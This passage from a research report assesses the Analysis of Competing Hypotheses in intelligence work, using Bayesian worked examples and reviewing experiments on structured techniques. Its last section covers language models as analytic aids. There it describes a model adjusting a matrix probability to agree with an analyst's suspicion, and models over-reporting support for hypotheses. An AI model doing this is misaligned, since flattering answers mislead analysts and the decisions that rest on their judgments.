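| Total | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

ACH goes wrong by omitting the first row and rounding every other penalty to zero or one, not by counting evidence against hypotheses.

The ranking is reversed in this example because the matrix has no row for the prior probabilities. If all three hypotheses had started out equally likely, Bayes' rule would also put invasion first, at 72%, and exercise last, at 11%. An analyst can add the prior as an item of evidence, such as "build-ups here rarely lead to war", but that gives invasion only one more inconsistent item. Invasion would then tie with the coercive signal, and exercise would still come last.

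Rounding loses the strength of the evidence. Suppose the probability that this army cancels leave for an exercise is 0.05 instead of 0.4. Every mark in the matrix stays the same, but under Bayes' rule the chance of an exercise falls from 48% to 10%.

A fixed cut-off can discard good evidence. Suppose the army requisitions refrigerated lorries from a local dairy, which has a probability of 0.02 under an exercise or a coercive signal and 0.2 under an invasion. The item counts as inconsistent with all three hypotheses, so an analyst looking only at the marks would delete it as useless, even though it is ten times as probable under an invasion as under either alternative.

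Analysts may not agree on what the marks mean. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) points out that ACH doesn't define consistency. Some analysts may take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and others the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. In the border example, the army has a 90% chance of cancelling leave if it is going to invade. But cancelled leave alone implies only a 10% chance of an invasion, because the army also cancels leave before many exercises, which are far more common than invasions. Two analysts who agree on every fact could therefore put opposite marks in the same cell.

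ACH also treats related items as if they were independent. Suppose this army always cancels leave when it moves its field hospitals. The second report then adds nothing to the first, and the chance of an invasion is 13%, not 23%, but the matrix still counts two items against an exercise. Someone who applied Bayes' rule carelessly would make the same mistake, but the rule provides a way to correct it, by asking how probable the second item is once the first is known. Karvetski and Mandel note that ACH offers no guidance on related items or on how to divide evidence into rows. An analyst could list the hospitals, their surgeons and their blood supplies separately, and so count one development as three items against an exercise.

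The result also depends on which hypotheses the analyst lists. An outbreak of disease in the camps could explain both the hospitals and the cancelled leave, but the method can't select it if nobody thinks of it. Bayes' rule has the same weakness, since a hypothesis that isn't on the list gets no probability.

ACH also has a problem with vague hypotheses. The hypothesis "The leaders are keeping their options open" might give each report a probability of 0.5, so it would have no inconsistent items and would tie with invasion for first place, even though it predicted neither report. Deception is an especially difficult case because almost any evidence is consistent with a good enough plan to deceive. Heuer has good reason to keep deception on the list, but a lack of inconsistent items is weak evidence for it.

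### Why defenders keep the matrix

Heuer anticipated part of this criticism. He calls the count "only a rough ranking" and insists that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. On this view, the matrix is useful mainly as a record that other people can inspect. If a colleague thinks field hospitals are routine on exercises, the colleague and the analyst can argue about that cell and look up past exercises, instead of exchanging general impressions about the army.

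A chat with a model is much harder to review in this way, because the reasons may be spread over 40 replies and the alternatives may never appear. The matrix might also have helped West Midlands Police. If officers had drawn one column for visiting fans as aggressors and another for them as targets, they would have had to consider how the Maccabi supporter in the canal fitted each explanation.

This is a good reason to prefer a matrix to an unstructured argument, but a weaker reason to prefer ACH to Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian calculation is also open to inspection. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) acknowledges that such calculations can't remove uncertainty or all subjective bias, but says their great virtue is that each step is transparent and open to explicit disagreement. In the border example, the most important number to argue about is the prior probability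 of an invasion, which has no cell in an ordinary ACH matrix.

Defenders can fairly reply that the prior for invasion is shaky, because it rests on one invasion in 20 build-ups. If the analyst raised it from 5% to 10% and lowered the prior for an exercise to 65%, invasion would narrowly become the most probable hypothesis, at 39% against 37%. The Covid paper also warns that simplified models tend to produce extreme results when they neglect unreliable data and uncertainty about the model itself. And if the analyst doesn't know how often armies cancel leave, a figure such as 0.4 is a guess.

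An analyst who doesn't write these numbers down still relies on some view of them. Writing them down lets a reviewer see that the ranking depends on whether invasions follow one in 20 build-ups or one in 10.

Analysts also have to record how the matrix changed. Heuer advises those who disagree with the result to look for a factor they left out and add it. That is sensible if they did forget something, but an analyst set on the exercise hypothesis could keep adding rows until the matrix supported it, and a model could suggest as many rows as needed. A reviewer who saw only the final version wouldn't know about the additions, but dated copies would show them. Heuer already recommends keeping a separate list of deleted evidence.

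A clear record doesn't guarantee a better judgment. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found that the technique had little or no overall benefit across six experiments.

### Versions with weights and probabilities

Some versions of ACH give more weight to better evidence. Karvetski and Mandel describe a program from the Palo Alto Research Center in which analysts rate each item's credibility and relevance as high, medium or low. The program converts these ratings into numbers and calculates an inconsistency score for each hypothesis. This helps when an unreliable report would otherwise count as much as a clear photograph. It wouldn't change which hypothesis ranks first in the border example, because no item is inconsistent with invasion, so its score stays at zero whatever the weights.

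Heuer's chapter suggests a more useful refinement, replacing the marks with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis is true. The border table gives these probabilities. An analyst who has them needs only the priors, and some care with related items, to apply Bayes' rule. The idea of using Bayes' rule in intelligence work is older than Heuer's book. The bibliography of *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) lists two articles on Bayes' theorem from the CIA's journal in 1972, including one that compared Bayesian and conventional methods of warning in the Sino-Soviet border dispute.

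Pope and Jøsang, in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, combine ACH with a form of probability that also represents a person's uncertainty. A patent for such a method, *Intelligence analysis method and system using subjective logic*, includes assigning a base rate to each hypothesis, which supplies the missing prior.

Bayesian methods can also allow for unreliable reports. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the source on the field hospitals knows the truth, and a 20% chance that the source is guessing and would report them half the time whether or not they exist. The probability of the report is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82, under an invasion, and 0.34 under an exercise. The report is therefore about 2.4 times as probable under an invasion as under an exercise, compared with three times if the source certainly knows.

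*Analytic Abduction* (2026) extends ACH by adding a formal way to represent how competing explanations interact and an explicit threshold for committing to one. ACH leaves both to the analyst's judgment. A simple threshold might require a hypothesis to reach 60% before a product presents it as the answer. The hypothesis in the exercise, at 48%, would fall short. If the analyst had set the threshold before opening the model, no amount of agreement in the chat would be a reason to lower it.

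## Do structured techniques make analysts more accurate?

In controlled experiments so far, people who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) judged probabilities no more accurately or coherently than people who used no technique, and they did slightly worse on a few measures. ACH helped analysts see which evidence was most useful, but it didn't improve their conclusions. Accuracy did improve when researchers corrected probabilities that added up to more than 100% and then averaged the answers of several analysts. Most of the experiments were small and used tidy problems, so they are stronger evidence that ACH is unproven than that it is harmful.

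Heuer's 1999 chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes the method (ACH) as a "surprisingly effective, proven process". In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues could point to only one experiment on its effectiveness, by Robert Folker of the US Air Force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that Folker found significant advantages over less formal approaches. But Cheikes and colleagues point out that Folker gave analysts two problems and ACH helped with only one.

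### Four meanings of "it works"

People who say that a structured technique works may mean one of four things. It may reduce confirmation bias, so that an analyst who thinks troops are on the border for an exercise still gives full weight to signs of an invasion, such as blood supplies. It may make the analyst's probabilities more accurate. It may make them more coherent, so that the chances of an exercise, a coercive signal and an invasion add up to 100%. Or it may leave a record of the reasoning that a colleague can follow.

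A technique can do one of these without the others. In the earlier border example, Bayes' rule gave probabilities of 48% for an exercise, 29% for a coercive signal and 23% for an invasion. If an analyst answered 5%, 15% and 80%, those probabilities would be coherent but badly wrong. An analyst with no favourite explanation could be just as wrong because of bad arithmetic.

### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

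Cheikes and colleagues asked 24 employees of a research corporation to weigh three possible explanations for the explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989: a sailor had rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity had set off the powder, or a crew member had planted a device. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. Half of them learned ACH from a tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The other half just read the evidence and rated it at the end. After each round, everyone divided 100 points among the explanations.

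To measure bias, the researchers checked whether people who favoured an explanation then rated the next round of evidence as more supportive of it. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Half the participants happened to have worked as intelligence analysts. Among the other half, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among the former analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH therefore seemed to help only the participants with no experience as analysts, although it was designed for analysts.

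Even the benefit to beginners is uncertain. It comes from comparing seven people with five. The statistical test also treated nine results from each person as independent observations, which makes a fluke look less likely than it is. The study can't show whether ACH brought anyone closer to the truth, because investigators never conclusively established what caused the explosion.

ACH changed how people misread irrelevant evidence. Without a matrix, they made 78 such errors, and in 61 of them they took the evidence as support for one of the explanations. With a matrix, they made 101 such errors, split almost evenly between taking the evidence as support and taking it as contradiction.

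Whitesmith's book chapter on serial position effects describes a 2016 experiment on the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches British analysts. Serial position effects are errors that depend on the order of the evidence, such as giving too much weight to the first report. Participants worked on a disguised version of the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which makes this one of the more realistic tests. ACH made no statistically significant difference to the share of people who showed either serial position effects or confirmation bias. However, the study had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, compared with 78% for a large one, so ACH may have helped somewhat without the experiment detecting it.

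Whitesmith's meta-analysis of related experiments found no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of judgment, so it is harder to dismiss a result just because the participants were students. But the meta-analysis also concluded that the volume of information, reliance on memory and accountability probably influence how much the order of information affects judgment. Few laboratory tasks combine all three as an analyst's job does.

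*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether analysts have the confirmation bias that ACH is meant to correct. The researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets short problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. The participants' choices showed that about 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% counted only supporting evidence, and 15% counted only contrary evidence, as ACH recommends.

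Two further problems differed only in how credible the evidence was. Of those who weighed both sides, 98% changed their answer when credibility changed, compared with three of the nine people who counted only contrary evidence. That second group was very small and its members chose their own strategy, so counting only contrary evidence may not have caused the difference. The study also could not detect the more worrying kinds of bias, such as adjusting the marks to suit a favourite hypothesis, because the marks were already filled in.

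The same paper tested the layout of the matrix on 161 university students and staff. Some saw hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, some in rows, and others read the same information as text. Those who saw hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone. If the result holds up with analysts, agencies could cheaply improve the matrix by putting hypotheses in rows.

Most of these experiments gave participants all the evidence, whereas an analyst working with an agreeable model may never see contrary reports. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment that came closer to this problem by letting 191 law students choose what further evidence to collect about a suspect. Students who had learned ACH mostly asked questions that could disprove the suspect's guilt, but so did students who had only read about cognitive bias. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the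 matrix.

### Does it make probabilities more accurate?

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) ran the most direct test, reported in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or to work however they liked. The analysts had 14 months' experience on average.

The problem concerned a man from an invented region with four tribes. Analysts saw each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in it, such as speaking a particular language or having a job. They also knew which of the characteristics the man had, and had to judge the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the correct answers, if the characteristics are independent within each tribe:

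| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Probability after the evidence | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the group without a technique and 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but it favours the analysts without a technique. If the sample is representative, a randomly chosen analyst from the ACH group would have a 62% chance of being less accurate than one from the other group.

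ACH is meant to rank hypotheses rather than estimate exact probabilities, but it didn't clearly improve the ranking either. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct order and 0 is no relationship, the ACH group averaged 0.29 and the others 0.24.

ACH did make analysts much better at judging which evidence was useful, apparently because they went through it row by row. The analysts rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe, and these ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness in the ACH group, compared with 0.17 in the other group. In the other group, analysts who rated the evidence better also tended to give more accurate answers, but in the ACH group they were hardly more accurate than those who rated it badly. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that ACH directs attention to individual items of evidence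 but offers only a crude count for combining them.

The problem was hard for ACH because the tribes differed so much in size. If all four had been equally common, the same evidence would have made Acanda the most probable tribe, at 36%, ahead of Conda at 33%. ACH doesn't account for prior probabilities, so it is likely to go wrong here. It might do better when the hypotheses start out about equally likely, but analysts can't count on that, and in the border example the prior probabilities were far from equal.

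### Did analysts told to use ACH actually use it?

The analysts assigned to use the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) mostly used only parts of it, although they had received half a day of training and had the steps in front of them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written workings of the same 50 analysts as the 2018 study. Their paper therefore explains the 2018 result but doesn't independently confirm it.

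| What the analysts did | Told to use ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Drew a matrix | 25 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Counted only the evidence against each hypothesis | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
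| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some totals are below 25 because some analysts left too little written work to assess. This matters most for the comparison of conclusions with workings, because the nine analysts missing from it may have been the least systematic.

Only five people followed ACH's central rule of counting only contrary evidence. Another 19 added up evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues regard as an improvement because it discards less information. Because so few followed the rule, the experiment tested what happens when an organisation trains analysts in ACH and tells them to use it, which is what a manager deciding whether to pay for the training needs to know. It did not test what ACH would achieve if everyone followed it perfectly.

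Intelligence organisations don't always follow Heuer's method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). A British defence manual tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. This is closer to Bayes' rule than to Heuer's count, although a Bayesian would multiply the probabilities. In an earlier study that Dhami and colleagues cite, army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

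The figures on population shares may be the most useful in the table. About half of the analysts without a technique used this information, but only three of those using ACH did. The ACH instructions had no step for it, though they didn't forbid it, and analysts following the procedure seem to have left out what it didn't include. Designers of checklists for work with language models should expect similar omissions.

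### Does it make probabilities more coherent?

In the tribe experiment, the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. Their total averaged 154% in the group without a technique and 177% in the ACH group, although that difference could be due to chance. People's totals often exceed 100% when they judge several hypotheses one at a time, because each seems fairly plausible by itself. When the same analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to nearly 100%.

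Karvetski and Mandel tested coherence using evidence described in words and source ratings rather than exact probabilities. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to play analysts deciding whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of six files contained a background check and claims from two informants. Half the participants worked through an imitation of the Palo Alto software for ACH, and the rest used no technique. Beforehand, all participants had assigned their own numbers to terms such as "likely" and "completely reliable", so the researchers could calculate what each person ought to conclude.

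ACH gave no advantage on any measure the researchers could compare. In both groups, the two probabilities added up to more than 100%, and people changed their minds too little. Answers calculated from their own numbers would have been 33 points away from 50-50 on average, but the answers they gave were only 13 points away. Some files were mirror images of each other, with the gang member and street artist swapped. Answers to a matching pair differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

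In their matrices, ACH users also mishandled claims from informants who were as likely to be wrong as right. Such claims should count equally for both hypotheses, but users marked them as favouring whatever the informant had said, with about 30% of the effect of a claim they considered certain. Three of these informants could therefore nearly cancel out one excellent source. The other group never filled in a matrix, so the experiment can't show whether ACH caused this mistake or merely exposed it.

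The participants weren't analysts, and they were introduced to ACH with a single slide. The experiment also measured coherence but not accuracy, because none of the files had a correct answer. But a third experiment, by the same researchers and a colleague, Irwin, had a similar result. Participants judged probabilities before and after using ACH, and their judgments were less coherent afterwards. They also tended to treat two perfectly correlated items as separate evidence, the mistake described earlier with field hospitals and cancelled leave.

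Mandel, Dhami and their co-authors, all sceptical of ACH, have run most of the experiments since 2018, which is a reason for some caution. But two studies from outside this group, one by the MITRE Corporation and one by Whitesmith, didn't find a dependable benefit for analysts either.

### What did improve accuracy

Mandel and colleagues then corrected their 50 analysts' probabilities in two steps. They first used coherentization, which replaces an analyst's probabilities with the closest set that obeys the rules of probability. When the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, this usually means subtracting the same amount from each probability so that they add up to 100%. They then averaged the corrected probabilities across analysts.

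For example, three analysts might judge the troops on the border. The error is the average distance between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 48%, 29% and 23%.

| | Exercise | Coercive signal | Invasion | Total | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 70% | 50% | 40% | 160% | 20 points |
| Analyst 2 | 40% | 50% | 55% | 145% | 20 points |
| Analyst 3 | 75% | 40% | 15% | 130% | 15 points |
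| Analyst 1, corrected | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% | 2 points |
| Analyst 2, corrected | 25% | 35% | 40% | 100% | 15 points |
| Analyst 3, corrected | 65% | 30% | 5% | 100% | 12 points |
| Average of the corrected answers | 46.7% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 100% | 2 points |

The correction removes the part of each error that comes from giving every hypothesis too high a probability. Averaging helps because the second analyst leans towards an invasion and the third towards an exercise. If all three had read the same one-sided summary from a model, they would probably lean the same way, and averaging would not remove that error.

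In the real data, the correction reduced the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 corrected answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the benefit from averaging came from the first three analysts. This sounds like a triumph for simple arithmetic, but two answers that take no analysis at all make a sobering comparison:

| Answer to the tribe problem | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 points |
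| Analysts using ACH | 26 points |
| Analysts using no technique | 21 points |
| All analysts, after correcting each total | 15 points |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 points |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 points |
| Average of all 50 corrected answers | 9 points |

Someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for each of the four tribes would have beaten the typical analyst, even after the correction. Someone who simply gave the population shares would have done nearly as well as all 50 analysts combined, but would have named the wrong tribe as the most probable. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing extreme answers and totals far above 100%, rather than from revealing expertise that the analysts' original answers had obscured.

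Mandel and colleagues found another sign of this. Averaging random numbers reduced their error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers did. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes steadily closer to the correct order, so the analysts did know something, and combining their answers made that easier to see. Averaging did not improve the ranking in the random numbers.

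These corrections are attractive as external commitments because an agency can fix the formula in advance, anyone can repeat the calculation, and a model's arguments can't change the formula. A model can still influence the numbers that go in, so averaging would offer little protection unless the analysts reached their numbers separately.

The corrections also require numerical probabilities. Under ICD 203, an analyst can call an exercise "likely" and both a coercive signal and an invasion "unlikely". The ranges for those terms add up to anywhere from 95% to 170%, so a reader cannot tell whether the judgments are coherent.

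Training can help too, if it teaches people how to combine evidence. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, analysts judged the probabilities of two hypotheses and then chose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the one they had rated as more probable, but 83% did after brief training in Bayesian reasoning. The training used diagrams that divide a population into groups, much like the earlier calculation with 10,000 imaginary build-ups. Working through these diagrams is a step-by-step written procedure, as ACH is, so the evidence against ACH isn't evidence against structured techniques in general.

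### The case for keeping the techniques

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, quotes the basic argument for these techniques from Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson. They argue that a technique has "face validity", meaning that it looks as though it should work, if it targets a known problem in human thinking and appears to reduce it. Face validity is a sensible reason to try a technique, but it doesn't show that the technique works, because the results for ACH show that a method can target a real problem without fixing it.

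Published reviews disagree about how much the evidence supports ACH. Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 core techniques concluded that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues quote that conclusion and reject it because the studies available at the time were tiny, often lacked a proper comparison group and rarely measured accuracy. Their objection is convincing for the studies described here. Folker's results were mixed, and the MITRE study found no benefit for experienced analysts. Another experiment had only 27 participants, all junior engineers, and compared ACH with two techniques that weren't designed for testing hypotheses.

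In a 2018 critique, Chang and colleagues challenged the argument that analysts must do something about bias, so an imperfect technique is better than none. According to Karvetski and Mandel, the critique used the term "noise neglect" for the intelligence community's failure to consider that a technique might make judgments less consistent. Each extra step requires a decision, such as whether an item is "inconsistent" or "very inconsistent", and people may decide differently each time. The later experiments lend this some support. Only one of the 25 analysts in the ACH group applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine in the other group whose scoring the researchers could assess.

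Defenders have a stronger argument when they say that laboratory problems are too simple. Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with a hard one. One plausible reason, though, is that a matrix stores information people would otherwise have to remember. Participants in the tribe experiment had 12 items on paper and little need for this help, but an analyst with 400 reports may need it badly. The MITRE study used 60 items but couldn't measure accuracy, so it is still unclear whether ACH helps with large amounts of evidence.

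Some defenders recommend the techniques for reasons other than accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that they produce explicit indicators in advance, which help people recognise weak signals before a threat is obvious. Researchers have tested whether the techniques produce indicators, but not whether those indicators lead to earlier warnings. In the ACH group of the 2019 study, 18 of the 25 analysts named at least one indicator. Together they listed 68, of which 22 would support their conclusion, 19 would count against it, and 27 could go either way.

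Structured techniques may also prompt analysts to consider more possibilities. Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 products from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. The minority that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. This is encouraging evidence from real intelligence work, but the techniques may not have caused the difference, because careful analysts may be more likely both to use them and to think broadly. Covering more outcomes also doesn't mean estimating their probabilities accurately.

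The RAND review also found that most agencies weren't systematically tracking how often their products used the techniques or what effect the techniques had. Nearly everyone interviewed said that many analysts find them too time-consuming, especially on short deadlines. Supporters replied that using them early saves time in editing. An agency could settle this disagreement fairly easily by comparing how long products take, including editing, with and without the techniques.

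Artner and colleagues cite academic studies of another technique, devil's advocacy, which sometimes increased people's confidence in the view it was supposed to challenge. They also cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate, although Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence agencies don't use scenarios to predict. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) found better results with a method for defining analytical questions. Participants who used it identified and interpreted important information that they might otherwise have overlooked, and their accuracy improved. Analysts decide what to look for before they fill in ACH's matrix, and structure may be more useful at that earlier stage.

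Heuer proposed group work as one of the main uses of ACH, but researchers have barely tested it. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of nine three-person student groups that all used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every group and was stronger where members started with similar beliefs. That suggests choosing colleagues who disagree, but the study can't show what ACH contributed because it had no groups working without it.

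Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose adding probabilistic reasoning and carefully designed forecasting questions to existing techniques. This would supply some of what ACH lacks, but the paper doesn't report an experiment.

The main reason to want ACH as an external commitment is the claim that it makes reasoning easier for others to follow. There is some evidence for this with a modified version. In a study of 20 students, those who used software that added prompts about premises and critical questions stated their assumptions more explicitly than those who used ordinary ACH, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. But a clear matrix helps a reviewer only if the analyst's conclusion depends on it, and nine of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that didn't match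 their own matrix.

A reviewer can at least see the mismatch by comparing the matrix with the conclusion, and can then ask about it. But none of these experiments gave a second person the matrix and asked them to find the error, so they don't show whether reviewers catch more mistakes this way.

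## Can a language model apply the techniques or check the standards?

Language models can list plausible hypotheses, fill in a matrix, and criticise and grade a draft within minutes. They are best at listing hypotheses. A single number can change the result of a matrix that a model fills in, and a model told to criticise a draft will find fault whether the draft is good or bad. Model graders tend to be generous, and some are noticeably less reliable on machine-written text. When one system both writes and checks a draft, the check is no longer external. A second model or a new conversation helps a little, but a person still has to open some of the reports.

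### Listing hypotheses

Early results were poor. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and four other models on three training exercises in which analysts piece together a plot from dozens of reports, many of them irrelevant. The models mostly summarised the reports and missed the hidden connections, even after the researchers added a memory system to track each line of inquiry.

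Models have improved a great deal since then, and *Before the Action*, from July 2026, is a much larger test. The researchers collected 988 documents in which experts explain something, such as accident reports, scientific papers and accounts of computer failures. They used a model to remove the conclusions and gave the remaining facts to 15 models, which had to propose hypotheses worth investigating and describe what would support them. Another model compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair in both orders so that an answer couldn't win just by coming first. The researchers used the results to give each model a rating, somewhat like a chess rating, with 1,500 as the starting point.

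Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest with 1,654, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (1,653) and GPT-5.4 (1,631). Kimi K2.5 scored lowest with 1,290. The researchers also had a model extract the experts' own hypotheses from the original documents, then entered them anonymously. These came fourth overall, with 1,591, and second in accident investigation, which is probably the closest of the six subjects to intelligence work.

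The judge assessed whether the hypotheses looked well grounded, distinct and useful, but not whether they were true. Pfaff warns that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and these could easily score well on this test. That matters less at the start of ACH than later, because the first step needs a full list and the evidence is supposed to remove the wrong entries. For example, the border analyst benefits from considering an outbreak of disease in the army's camps even if there turns out not to be one.

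It matters more if the analyst doesn't look beyond the list. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on these tools, found no paper that measured whether the tools improved people's decisions.

*Before the Action* also let the models choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH. On average across the six subjects, the techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. Kimi's share of comparisons won rose from 12% to 21%, while Opus's fell from 72% to 57%. Strong models were no more likely to benefit than weak ones.

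The techniques' effect differed by subject, which those averages don't show. In accident investigation, finance and computer failures, where models could submit several hypotheses, the techniques raised the average rating for 11 of the 15 models. In the three scientific subjects, where each model submitted only one hypothesis, they lowered it for 12 of the 15. Most of Opus's loss came from the scientific subjects. These results would make sense if techniques for comparing explanations help mainly when an answer can include more than one, as it usually can in intelligence problems.

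The researchers noticed that the techniques could backfire, because some models worked out several good explanations and then left most of them out of the final answer. An analyst who uses a model for this should therefore also ask for its intermediate work.

### Filling in the matrix

Few studies have directly tested language models on ACH. In *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) gave GPT-4 Heuer's eight steps, some background on the war in Ukraine, and the question of whether Russia would use nuclear weapons there. The model proposed three hypotheses: Russia would use nuclear weapons, fight only a conventional war, or use nuclear weapons only as a bargaining tool. It then filled in a matrix and chose the third.

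Coulthart and colleagues didn't score the result, but they compared it to a first draft by an entry-level analyst. However, the last two hypotheses overlap, since a government can threaten to use nuclear weapons while fighting an entirely conventional war. The model could not have separated them, however carefully it filled in the cells.

Some evidence on the cells themselves is favourable. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) describes experiments in which models rated how consistent pairs of statements were, and it claims "superhuman fidelity" for some of the models. Spotting a contradiction is easier than judging a probability, though. Field hospitals are consistent with an exercise, for example, but the analyst needs to know how often armies bring them to one, and that depends on what happened at past exercises.

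Models may also find support for a hypothesis too often. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a study that asked free versions of ChatGPT whether research supported published hypotheses. Hoodline's *WSU Study Says ChatGPT Flunks Basic Reality Check* (2026) reports that the study used 719 hypotheses from business journals. In 2025 the model was right 80% of the time overall but identified only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had failed to support. These figures imply that the research supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, so answering "supported" every time would have scored at least 76%. This was a small model, and stronger ones may do much better. But ACH relies on the "inconsistent" marks, so an agency should test specifically how well its model finds those.

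Famous historical cases are a poor test of a model's probabilities. *Natural Language Input, Semantic Track Representation, and LLM Inference* (2026) gives an example in which a model reads reports about Mohamed Atta, one of the 9/11 hijackers, and assigns a 72% probability to a plan to use an airliner as a weapon. The model's training text covered the attacks, so its estimate doesn't show how it would have judged the same reports without knowing the outcome, as an analyst in the summer of 2001 had to.

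In the border example, the analyst put the probability of seeing field hospitals during an exercise at 0.3. If the analyst begins to suspect that the build-up is a threat and tells the model so, the model might output 0.1 instead, with a fluent paragraph on why exercises seldom need surgeons. Another analyst, who thinks an exercise is more likely, might get 0.6 with an equally fluent paragraph. The table shows the effect of changing this number while every other number stays the same.

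| Probability of field hospitals during an exercise | Exercise | Coercive signal | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| 0.3 (original) | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 19% | 16% |

At 0.1 a coercive signal becomes the most probable explanation, and at 0.6 an exercise goes from "roughly even chance" to "likely". One cell filled in to agree with the analyst has decided the result. The matrix still looks rigorous because it has the same rows and the arithmetic is correct. If the analyst used ordinary ACH marks, a reviewer couldn't see the change from 0.3 to 0.1, since both count as inconsistent.

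A reviewer can deal with this by finding the value at which the leading explanation changes. Here it changes at about 0.18, from a coercive signal below that value to an exercise above it. Fourteen of the past build-ups on this border were exercises, so the ranking depends on whether the army brought field hospitals to at least three of them. Someone can look that up without a model, preferably before the model has suggested a number. If no records exist, the analyst should state in the product that its leading explanation rests on a guess.

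### Arguing against the analyst

People often make poor devil's advocates. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that they can struggle to argue for things they don't believe, which leaves their objections superficial. A language model can write a fluent case for almost anything. Coulthart and colleagues used GPT-4 to attack the Iran section of a public US threat assessment. Its output included an objection that the passage on cyber capabilities was vague and a request for a timeline for a possible nuclear weapon. These are sensible points, though a critic could raise them about nearly any short public assessment.

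*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging experiment. In it, 138 groups of three people each chose the best of three job candidates. Each person had only part of the information, and each person's part pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew. In 92 of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another option if everyone seemed to agree too quickly. It couldn't see the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't steer anyone towards the right answer. Groups with GPT-5 chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it.

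The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from devil's advocacy, because the model also did the other two things. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to reach a unanimous vote of any kind. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model helping people agree rather than from its criticism.

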